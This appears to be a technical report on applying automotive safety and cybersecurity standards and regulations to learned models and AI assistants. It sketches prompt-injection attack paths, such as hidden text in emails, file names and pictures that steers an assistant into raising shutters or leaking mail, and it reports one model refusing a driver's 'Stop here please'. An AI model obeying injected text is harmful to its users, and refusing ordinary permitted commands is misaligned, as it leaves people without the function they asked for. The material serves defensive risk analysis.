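ISO/PAS 8800 leaves ISO 26262 in force for the conventional parts of a function and adds its own life cycle for the learned part. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies this division to a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge. The first step is to identify the parts that ISO 26262 still covers unchanged, which are the hardware and software surrounding the AI system. The AI system and its model then fall under ISO/PAS 8800.

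Much of the work moves from code to data. In ISO's specification, a data set has a life cycle much like software's, with its own safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. In the skateboarder example, engineers might conclude from the safety analysis that the model's failure to detect people on wheels is a likely cause of accidents. They could then require 2,000 images of such people, at least a quarter of them taken at night. During verification they would check that the images exist and are correctly labeled, and during validation, whether they resemble the streets where the cars will drive.

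The developers also set measurable targets for the model. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* lists sources for these requirements, including the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, the definition of its input space, and insufficiencies found in operation. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, but nobody has done this for automation level 3. Developers can't work out how many pedestrians the detector may miss just from the number of fatal accidents per billion kilometres that society would accept, because the answer also depends on the other sensors, the planning software and the traffic.

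The assurance argument uses the data, the targets and the test results to convince an assessor, who may accept it too easily. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) adopts Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby that guards against this by recording defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false. For example, a defeater for the claim that the detector finds 99.9 percent of pedestrians could be that all the test images come from the same three cities as the training images. The developers must then answer the defeater with evidence, such as tests in a fourth city, or weaken the claim.

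On 10 February 2026, ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision. The specification covers the principles of machine learning without going into particular methods such as deep neural networks. A technical report on applying it to automotive use cases has been in preparation since June 2026, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

### A safety argument for spoken driving commands

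Feakins and colleagues wrote an assurance argument for a language model that turns a driver's spoken orders into driving commands, then looked for the evidence it would need. They used goal structuring notation, a kind of diagram in which claims branch into narrower claims until each ends in evidence. The top claim concerns the language-model feature within a particular vehicle and area of use. Below it, the argument follows one hazardous event, delayed steering, and two possible causes:

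- Misalignment: the developers must choose a suitable model, evaluate it for use in the car, and add guardrails, including a monitor.
- Latency, the delay before the system acts: they must control it through the computing hardware, the choice of model, and continuous testing and monitoring.

For evidence, they used Talk2Drive, an open-source voice control system. Whisper, a speech recognition program, transcribes the command, and a language model selects a script for the car to execute. They spoke 30 standard commands into a laptop, ten each for motorways, intersections and parking, and repeated this for four models. They compared the chosen scripts with those that Talk2Drive's simple keyword rules would select.

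| Model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Agreement with keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s for the language model alone | 105.1 s | 19 of 30 |

At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels 51 metres during the shortest mean delay and 2.9 kilometres during the longest single delay. Speech recognition alone took between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds on average, so the mean delay would exceed one second even if the language model responded instantly.

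Feakins and colleagues conclude that models which reason step by step before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars. They base this on Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and they abandoned the test of the Pro model because it was so slow. Results from two models made by one company, in one set-up, support only the narrower conclusion that this set-up is too slow. A smaller model that runs in the car might do better, and the same argument could be used to evaluate it.

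Feakins and colleagues stress that the agreement figures are not success rates, because the keyword rules can be wrong. The rules responded to "Please speed up" with a change to the left lane, as did all four models. When the driver remarked that the vehicle in front was weird, the rules selected a change to the right lane. GPT-5.2 adjusted the speed instead, which counts as a disagreement but may well be safer.

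Individual errors are more informative. In Claude Opus 4.5's run, Whisper returned an empty transcript for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the model chose a change to the left lane. In GPT-5.2's run, Whisper turned an English sentence about parking into Welsh, and the model still selected a script, which happened to be the one the rules chose. In both cases, a safe system would have asked the driver to repeat the command. The commands were spoken again for each model, so the transcripts differed, and part of the difference between the models comes from Whisper.

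GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the four models, responded to "Stop here please" with an apology that it could not assist. The other three selected the stop script. In a moving car, such a refusal leaves the driver without the function they asked for, although it can be a sensible response to a dangerous question in a chat window.

Most of the argument remains unsupported. For misalignment, the method for choosing a model is largely untested, the evaluation found errors that a carmaker would first have to correct, and it is unclear how the monitor would work. For latency, the measured delays contradict the claim for most of the models. The argument also covers only one hazardous event, so it has no branch for a refusal to stop, and it leaves out prompt injection. Feakins and colleagues present their 30 commands as proof that such failures can happen and don't estimate how often they do.

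### How many failure-free trials a low rate needs

Suppose a newer model carries out all 30 commands correctly. If its true failure rate is p, it completes n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, derive from this how many failure-free trials testers need before they can say, with confidence 1 − α, that the rate is below p:

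n ≥ −ln(α) / p.

Showing at 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p takes about 3 divided by p trials without a failure. Thirty such trials show only that the rate is below about 10 percent. A rate below one in 1,000 needs 3,000 trials, and one below one in a million needs 3 million. The ASIL D limit for random hardware failures, 10 per billion hours, doesn't apply to software, but showing that a model meets the same limit would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of continuous driving. If one failure occurs, the number of trials needed rises to about 4.7 divided by p. If the developers retrain the model to correct the failure, they have to start counting again.

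Gottschalk and colleagues worked out what direct evidence of better-than-human driving would cost in Germany. In their most favourable case, human drivers cause one fatal accident every 250 million kilometres, the automated car must be ten times safer, and perception may account for half of the acceptable risk. If testers label one image for every ten metres, they would need 1.5 trillion images, and labelling them would cost 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Simulation makes trials cheaper, but testers then need evidence that a simulated pedestrian is as hard to recognise as a real one.

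This kind of evidence fails against an attacker, however large the sample, because the formula assumes that inputs in use resemble those in the test. Suppose a detector misreads one stop sign in 10 million. It would have a 74 percent chance of passing three million tests without a failure, and its developers could truthfully report a very low error rate for ordinary traffic. That rate would not apply at a junction where an attacker has put up a sign that causes the error.

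More tests of the same kind don't solve the problem, because an attacker can look for whatever the tests left out. Useful security evidence records who tried to break the system, what skill and access they had, how long they tried, and what they found. A cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) can set how much of this work the developers must do, but it doesn't turn the result into a failure rate.

### Two learned models sharing an ASIL D requirement

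ISO 26262 allows ASIL decomposition, in which engineers split a demanding requirement between two parts if each part can meet it alone and the two are sufficiently independent. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, a C and an A, or a D and a QM. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, each pair adds up to 4.

Decomposition is especially attractive for learned models because independence would make testing practical. In Gottschalk and colleagues' most favourable case, perception is allowed to cause one fatal accident in 5 billion kilometres, and showing this directly would take about 15 billion test kilometres without such an accident. If either of two independent detectors is enough to prevent the accident, each can be allowed to fail far more often, because both must fail at once for the accident to happen. Their formula then gives about 260,000 test kilometres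 for each detector, a total nearly 29,000 times smaller.

The whole saving depends on independence. Let each detector miss one pedestrian in 1,000, so p = 0.001, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, from 0 for none to 1 for identical errors. The probability that both miss the same pedestrian is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

| Correlation ρ | Both detectors miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 pedestrian in 1,000,000 |
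| 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,670 |

If the two detectors' misses have a correlation of only 0.01, both miss together 11 times as often as they would if they were independent. At a correlation of 0.6, the second detector catches only 40 percent of the first one's misses, compared with 99.9 percent under independence.

The last row is close to what Gottschalk and colleagues measured. They trained networks to classify small images of letters, digits and everyday objects, and varied the training data, the architecture and the starting weights. Even among the most diverse networks, errors had a correlation of nearly 0.6. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Using different sensors, which they imitated with different views of three-dimensional digits, worked better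 but did not give the full benefit of independence.

These are small academic tasks, and the misses of two pedestrian detectors on real roads could be less correlated, but somebody would have to prove it. To show that both detectors miss the same pedestrian less than once in 500,000 cases, testers need about 1.5 million labelled cases without a joint miss. Decomposition was supposed to avoid such a large test. If both suppliers trained on data without skateboarders, there is also reason to expect both detectors to miss them, and two ASIL B detectors don't add up to ASIL D.

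Software can allow for correlated errors by keeping several interpretations of a scene instead of committing to one. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) tested this on artificial errors with a shared cause. Although the method wrongly treated the errors as independent, its set of possible situations contained the true one as often as intended. However, the set was up to 4.6 times larger than necessary. In a car, a larger set would mean braking for more objects that might not be there.

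### A conventional monitor around the model

Developers can instead split an ASIL D requirement by assigning ASIL D to a conventional monitor and QM to the learned model, so that the monitor alone must meet the safety requirement. Engineers can write the monitor's specification, review its code and measure its coverage, so the methods in Part 6 of ISO 26262 work as intended for it.

To meet the goal that the car shall not brake at full force without a valid reason, the monitor could allow full braking only if the radar also detects a close, fast-approaching object in the path. A detector that mistakes a bridge's shadow for an obstacle could then no longer trigger full braking by itself. The engineers still have to check that the detector and the radar fail independently, because a metal bridge can also produce a strong radar echo, though they can predict this from the radar thresholds.

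The same monitor makes the opposite error, failing to brake fully for a pedestrian, more likely. If the detector misses 0.1 percent of pedestrians and the radar fails to confirm 2 percent, the car doesn't brake fully for about 2.1 percent. A reasonable compromise is to let the detector trigger gentle braking on its own and require confirmation only for full braking. No simple monitor can take over the goal of braking for every pedestrian, because it would have to recognise pedestrians itself. The method therefore suits goals that forbid an action, such as a payment above a limit, better than goals that require the system to detect something.

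Salay and Czarnecki describe a related design, in which a conventional program handles every input its rules cover and passes only the rest to the learned model. For voice control, such a program could check the transcript for the word "stop" and halt the car without consulting the language model. Talk2Drive's keyword rules chose the stop script for "Stop here please", so this design would have prevented GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal and removed the language model's share of the delay. Conventional rules can also be wrong. A crude one would halt the car for "Don't stop here", and one of Talk2Drive's rules chose a lane change for "Please speed up", but engineers can find and correct both mistakes by reading a few lines of code.

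## After deployment: updates, monitoring and divided responsibility

The test results in an assurance argument describe one version of a system at one time. A car may stay on the road for fifteen years while its software, the traffic around it and attackers' methods all change, and an AI assistant can change more than that in a month. Engineers therefore need a rule for deciding when a finished HARA or TARA no longer describes the system.

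### What counts as a change

Here, a change to the item is anything that makes an entry in the analysis untrue, whether that entry is part of the item definition, an assumption, a rating or a test result. Such a change can happen without a new release. If a bank raises an assistant's daily transfer limit from 500 to 5,000 euros, nobody has altered the assistant, but a wrong payment can now cost ten times as much. A release that only changes the colours of the settings page, however, may leave every entry true.

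Vehicle law already contains a similar criterion. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which covers software updates, requires manufacturers to assess whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification". New weights for a learned model nearly always meet this condition, because the old version's test results are weak evidence about the new one.

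### How a new finding reopens a TARA

ISO/SAE 21434 requires companies to keep looking for new threats until they end cybersecurity support for a product. The definitions in ISO/SAE's standard imply the following sequence, shown here for a mail assistant:

1. Staff collect cybersecurity information, such as researchers' posts, customers' complaints and the assistant's own logs. Nobody has yet decided whether it is relevant.
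2. They compare it with triggers, which are criteria chosen in advance. The triggers could be the name of the model, the name of each tool, and the words "prompt injection". Information that proves relevant is a cybersecurity event, even if no attack has taken place.
3. They ask whether the event reveals a weakness, meaning a defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour.
4. If an attacker could use the weakness as part of an attack path, it is a vulnerability, and analysts rate the path.
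5. The company decides how to treat the vulnerability and tracks the work. If attackers may already be exploiting it, the company also starts an incident response.

The word "characteristic" suits learned models because a detector's sensitivity to small changes in an image counts as a weakness even if its developers would not call it a defect.

The standard gives little help with the TARA itself. Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434*, found only a side note that analysts can update threat scenarios while they evaluate an event. They propose that if a new weakness lies on a known attack path, analysts update its feasibility and risk. If it lies on no known path, the analysts have overlooked a threat. Suppose a researcher steers the assistant with text hidden in the file name of an attachment, and the TARA has no path that starts with file names. The analysts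 should add one and then ask which other sources of text they missed. Incidents can also change the damage scenarios, by showing that a known harm is worse than expected or by revealing a new one.

Grimm and colleagues also object that a company following the standard can start incident response only from within vulnerability management. An operator might see a thousand private emails leaving an account before anyone knows how the attacker did it. It is sensible to switch off the sending tool first and look for the cause afterwards. Grimm and colleagues therefore want a separate incident process that starts immediately and repeats until the company has contained the attack and recovered.

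In automotive risk analysis, engineers are expected to trace a vulnerability from its origin, often a single line of code, through the component to the vehicle. A vulnerability in a learned model has no such line of code, but engineers can instead start from the source of the text that exploited it and follow that text to the tool that acted.

Monitoring also creates risks. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires carmakers to be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs, while respecting the privacy of owners and drivers. An assistant's logs would contain its users' letters, so the TARA should include the logs as a new asset.

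ISO's working draft *Road vehicles — Retrospective safety performance assessment for Automated Driving Systems* covers assessments of automated vehicles after deployment but excludes near misses and other outcomes without a crash. That exclusion would work poorly for an AI assistant, because users often catch its mistakes before they cause harm. Its developer would notice problems earlier by counting the actions users reverse than by counting losses.

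### Which entries to redo

The table lists six changes that are typical of AI systems and the entries that each one affects.

| Change | HARA and safety evidence | TARA and security evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Different model behind the same interface | Malfunctions, all tests of the model, controllability if it acts faster | Attack paths through the model, their feasibility, assumptions about the supplier |
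| Altered system prompt | Malfunctions the prompt was meant to prevent, tests of general behaviour | Feasibility of paths the prompt was meant to block, confidentiality of any secrets in it |
| New tool | Item definition, malfunctions, hazardous events and their ratings | Item definition, assets, damage scenarios, attack paths |
| Accumulated memory | Malfunctions caused by old or wrong notes | Paths through the memory, the time for which planted text survives |
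| Shifted inputs | Exposure, triggering conditions, tests on the new inputs | Usually nothing, unless new people can supply inputs |
| Newly published attack | Nothing, unless it reveals a new hazardous event | Feasibility, risk value, cybersecurity claims |

Giving the system a new tool requires the most reanalysis, because the tool can add kinds of harm that the analysts never considered. A published attack requires the least, though it may be the most urgent to address. Feasibility ratings can also become outdated without any such event.

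A hazard's ASIL can rise without any change to the car if the inputs to the rating change. Suppose engineers rated a collision with an electric scooter S3, E2 and C3 when scooters were rare, which gives ASIL B. If scooters become common enough for E3, the rating rises to ASIL C, and a function developed to ASIL B no longer meets the required level.

An assistant's memory changes with every conversation, so analysts can't redo the TARA each time. They have to cover anything the memory might contain and reopen the TARA only when the rules for adding to it change, for example if the assistant starts storing text from strangers' emails.

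### A new model behind an old interface

Suppose a company sells a home assistant that reads its user's mail and controls motorised windows and shutters. The company buys its language model as an online service. The supplier then replaces the model, but the request format and the tools stay the same.

The safety engineers start with the fall from an upstairs window, which they had rated S3, E2 and C3. These ratings depend on the child and the house rather than the model, so the fall remains ASIL B. In tests, the old model opened windows only when somebody named them, but the new one also opens them when the user asks for a cooler house. The engineers add "opens a window that nobody named" to the list of malfunctions and rate the resulting fall ASIL B as well. A mechanical stop on the window already protects against it.

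The security analysts review a damage scenario in which an attacker raises the bedroom shutter and strangers photograph the residents. They had rated its privacy impact severe and the feasibility of one attack path, hidden text in an email, medium, because a filter checks the text of emails. Together these ratings gave a risk value of 4. Testers succeeded in 4 of 400 attempts against the old model and none of 400 against the new one. This is only weak evidence of improvement, because if the two models were equally vulnerable, all four successes would be against the old one about one time in 16. The testers had also written their attacks for the old model. The analysts leave the feasibility rating at medium until somebody has tried to write attacks for the new one.

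They then find a second attack path. The company's software has always passed attached pictures to the model. The old model ignored them, but the new one can read text in them, and the filter doesn't examine them. Anyone can put an instruction in a picture within minutes, so the feasibility is high and the risk value rises to 5. The item has gained an attack path although its interfaces look the same as before. The company can stop passing on pictures until the filter can read them, which brings the value back to 4, or keep the old model for as long as the supplier offers it.

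All this assumes that the supplier announced the replacement. Otherwise, the customer may have to detect it by testing. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 2 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the customer needs about 2,300 trials of each version.

### How carmakers divide the work with suppliers

A carmaker and its supplier record who does which security task in a cybersecurity interface agreement. For each task, the agreement can name who is responsible, who is accountable, who supports the work, and whom to consult or inform. Companies share as little of their TARA results as they can, because the results describe how to attack a product. Drawing on discussions with practitioners in at least seven automotive companies, Grimm and colleagues found no common format for exchanging these results. They want the agreement to specify what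 the parties will share and the method used for any ratings they share. They add that the agreement has to last beyond development, because vulnerabilities keep appearing while the cars are in use.

A supplier that doesn't know which vehicle will contain its component can develop it out of context, assuming the security requirements and surroundings instead of receiving them from a customer. The standard's example is a processing unit that different companies integrate into different items. Its supplier might assume that only workshop staff can reach the debugging port. Each customer then checks that assumption against its own car. If anyone can unclip the panel covering the port, the assumption is false, and the customer has to block the port or repeat the part of the analysis that relied on the assumption.

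The carmaker's cybersecurity claims record what it relies on the supplier to do after delivery. For the processing unit, one claim could be that the supplier will report any flaw it finds in the start-up check. The monitoring staff then have to check whether it does.

### A general-purpose model as a component out of context

General-purpose models, such as the language models behind most assistants, are learned models that many companies can use for many tasks. The provider of such a model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to sort newsletters or to control windows. The deployer (here, the company that builds the model into a product and runs it) can't see the training. Like the carmaker in Feakins and colleagues' safety argument, the deployer can choose, test and restrict the model but has to take the training on trust.

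Out-of-context development allows a provider to build a component without knowing how it will be used, but a model provider can promise less than a hardware supplier. The supplier of a processing unit can state a requirement that should hold for every input, such as that the unit rejects software without a valid signature. A model provider can report that the model resisted 99 percent of the attacks in a test, but the deployer's attackers will choose different ones.

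The assumptions are also hard to write. "Customers will use the model responsibly" is too vague to check. "No text from outsiders reaches the model while it has access to a payment tool" is precise, but it rules out the invoice assistant that many customers want to build. If somebody planted examples in the training data, the deployer cannot find out beforehand and needs the provider's records to find out afterwards.

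A deployer could still ask for an agreement with these terms:

- The provider announces each replacement in advance and keeps the old version available for some months.
- It reports attacks that it learns of, including those on other customers' products.
- It keeps records of the training data and searches them when a customer reports a suspicious failure.
- It names somebody who can respond to an incident at any hour.

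None of these terms requires the provider to know how the model will be used or the deployer to see how it was trained. They let the deployer manage the model as an untrusted part and place the strict requirements on the conventional code around it. They don't justify giving the model an ASIL or a feasibility target of its own. The deployer also has to record a claim it cannot verify, such as "The provider has checked its training data for planted examples". If that claim is false, every product built on the model has the same hidden weakness. PAS 11281, the revised code of practice for connected vehicles (BSI, 2026), covers risks of this kind, which look minor in isolation but grow once companies depend on each other.

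### What providers disclose

Large model developers publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, the tests it went through and some of its known weaknesses. Some also let outside assessors examine their models. The table compares common practice with what a deployer would expect from an automotive supplier.

| Deployer's need | Automotive supplier | Provider of a general-purpose model |
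|---|---|---|
| Division of tasks | Interface agreement for the component | Standard terms, with room for large customers to negotiate |
| Assumptions about use | Stated so that the customer can check them | Usage policies and general guidance |
| Security analysis | Selected attack paths and ratings, in confidence | Published test results for the model |
| Evidence about development | Records that an assessor can inspect | An outline of the training, with more access for chosen assessors |
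| News after delivery | Vulnerability reports for an agreed period | Release notes, and other reports as the provider sees fit |

System cards are public, which is an advantage over the automotive arrangement, where a supplier shares its TARA only with the company it supplies. But a system card describes the model before a deployer adds its prompt, tools and memory, and the deployer's attack paths run through those additions.

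Outside assessments also often address a different question. The UK AI Security Institute and Irregular, in the tests described earlier, both measured how well GPT-6 Astra could attack other systems. A company that builds a mail assistant needs such results, but it also needs to know how easily others could attack the model through an email, and that is the result that belongs in the feasibility column of its TARA.

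### UN Regulations 155 and 156 in operation

To get type approval under UNECE's Regulation 155, a carmaker must show that it has identified and managed supplier-related risks. The authority must refuse approval if it receives too little information to judge the vehicle's security, so the carmaker has to get information from its suppliers. Suppliers can protect their know-how by having the authority treat the details as confidential. A carmaker that buys a language model for its vehicles would therefore be responsible for obtaining evidence that the model's provider may not normally release.

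The management system must cover a vehicle type until none of its vehicles is still in operation. The system's certificate lasts at most three years. At least once a year, the manufacturer must report the results of its monitoring, including new attacks, and confirm that its protective measures still work. It must also notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's technical performance in cybersecurity.

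Regulation 155 goes further than ISO/SAE 21434 by requiring the risk assessment to consider interactions with external systems. Its list of threats includes attacks on back-end servers and staff who abuse their access to them. The carmaker therefore has to assess how a manipulated answer from a voice assistant's language model could affect the car, even if the model runs in a data centre.

Before each update, UNECE Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to identify the systems that depend on the updated part, check that the update is compatible with the vehicles that will receive it, and determine whether it affects any approved system or adds a function. The manufacturer must then record the update's purpose, the functions it may affect, and confirmation that it passed verification and validation.

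Software in this regulation includes digital data, so new weights for a pedestrian detector in the car would count as an update. Replacing a model in a data centre probably wouldn't, because the regulation defines an update as a package, and nobody installs anything in the car. The duty to notify modifications under Regulation 155 might still apply, but only if the change affects the vehicle's cybersecurity. A major change to a voice assistant that runs in a data centre could therefore be made without the checks that a new headlamp program would need.

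Committees are revising both regulations. The World Forum, the UN body responsible for them, adopted a new series of amendments to Regulation 156 by 42 votes to none, according to *UN R156*, an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. According to a later clarification on the site, a manufacturer updating registered vehicles will need a software identification number for each type approval it assesses during the update. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan to add provisions on software identification and updates to 13 regulations, including those on braking and steering.

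GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September 2026 a UN working group was also considering component approvals under Regulation 155. These would let an authority approve a part separately from the vehicle. That could make work easier for suppliers of control units, but the same questions about assumed use would remain for a language model.

### Vehicles and other systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for high-risk AI systems and for general-purpose models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI of 8 July 2026, amended it.

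The AI Act lists the vehicle type-approval regulations in Section B of its Annex I, and the amending regulation explains that systems under that section are "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the Act. Sectoral laws are to incorporate corresponding requirements in due course. For aviation, the wording reproduced in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* says that the Act's high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts detailed rules, and the AI Act added similar instructions to vehicle law. A carmaker therefore doesn't have to compile a risk management file under the AI Act for its pedestrian detector, but it must comply with type-approval law, including the two UN regulations.

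Other AI systems count as high-risk if they are safety components of certain regulated products, or if they serve listed purposes such as selecting job applicants. Their providers will have to run a risk management process throughout each system's life, protect the system against attacks such as data poisoning, and monitor it after sale. The Act's closest equivalent to a cybersecurity interface agreement is in Article 25, which requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers specifying the information and technical access the provider needs.

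None of these duties applies yet. The rules for the listed purposes apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The delay is partly due to missing standards. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, covering quality management, had appeared. A provider that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, so many companies are waiting for the rest.

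The amended Act also narrows what counts as a safety component. Under its recitals, a system fulfils a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for convenience or user assistance don't qualify. In a HARA, by contrast, analysts consider what could happen if the function malfunctioned. A window control that its maker sells as a convenience has no safety function under the Act, although the HARA of the same window gave ASIL B.

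The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training content, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, including the type and origin of the training data and how the provider selected it. Providers of models with systemic risk must also carry out adversarial tests, protect the model against attack, and report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

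This gives a deployer part of what an automotive supplier would owe, mainly the description of the component. It doesn't include attack paths or require the provider to warn the deployer about each new attack, and incident reports go to regulators, not to customers. The European Parliament notes that the Commission had not yet requested harmonised standards for these models by October 2026, and refers providers to a code of practice.

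The EU's AI Office normally supervises an AI system when companies in the same group develop both the system and its model. If an unrelated company builds the system on a model it bought, a national authority supervises the system, and an investigator may need to work with two authorities to trace one failure.

### Whether any law requires a TARA outside vehicles

No EU law requires a TARA of an AI system outside vehicles, and no country outside the EU is known to require one by name. Even Regulation 155 mentions ISO/SAE 21434 only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know.

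Some laws require a similar analysis. The EU's AI Act requires a risk management process for high-risk systems, once that requirement applies. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties are due to apply from December 2027, requires makers of products with digital elements to assess cybersecurity risks and keep the assessment up to date. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act would probably cover a home assistant sold with a speaker or a phone application, but generally not a mail assistant that runs purely as a web service. The mail assistant's developer need not then carry out either analysis, unless somebody uses the assistant for one of the AI Act's listed purposes.

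### The case for importing the automotive scheme, and against

Automotive practice makes someone responsible for each open question. The agreement with the supplier states who monitors, who decides whether a finding matters, and who updates the entry it affects. AI developers already collect attacks and change their defences, as Google does for Gemini, but a deployer usually can't see which of its own assumptions a change has affected. A law modelled on Regulation 155 would make the deployer responsible for finding out. Deployers would then have a reason to press their providers for the missing information, as carmakers press their suppliers.

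Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mostly bought time. A compulsory TARA would add to the burden, particularly for small companies without security analysts. This objection is weaker if companies can use the TARA for the risk management that the Act already requires. They will need a method for that work, and few of the standards that should supply one exist.

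The time needed for reviews depends heavily on how often the system changes. Suppose a TARA contains 300 attack paths, an analyst needs half an hour to review each, and the developer changes the assistant every two weeks. A full review takes 150 hours, which adds up to 3,900 hours a year, or the work of more than two people. If the analysts use triggers to limit each review to a tenth of the paths, they need 390 hours a year. That workload is manageable for a company whose assistant makes payments, but hard to justify for one whose assistant sorts newsletters.

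Official procedures are also too slow for deployed AI systems. Type approval suits a product that changes a few times a year, but requiring an authority to approve each new system prompt would delay urgent repairs as well as risky features. The developer could instead install repairs first and notify the authority afterwards, but wait for approval before adding a tool that can cause a new kind of harm.

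The most serious objection to the scheme is that it can give false assurance. A risk value of 2 looks the same whether it comes from hundreds of tests or one analyst's guess, and a management system's certificate can remain valid for three years after the feasibility ratings behind it have gone out of date. Regulation 155 limits this problem by requiring vehicle tests and yearly confirmation that the measures still work, but a year is too long for an AI assistant. A law that applied the scheme to AI would also have to require the version, date and measured attack success rate next to every risk value, so that buyers can tell whether the value still describes the product on sale.
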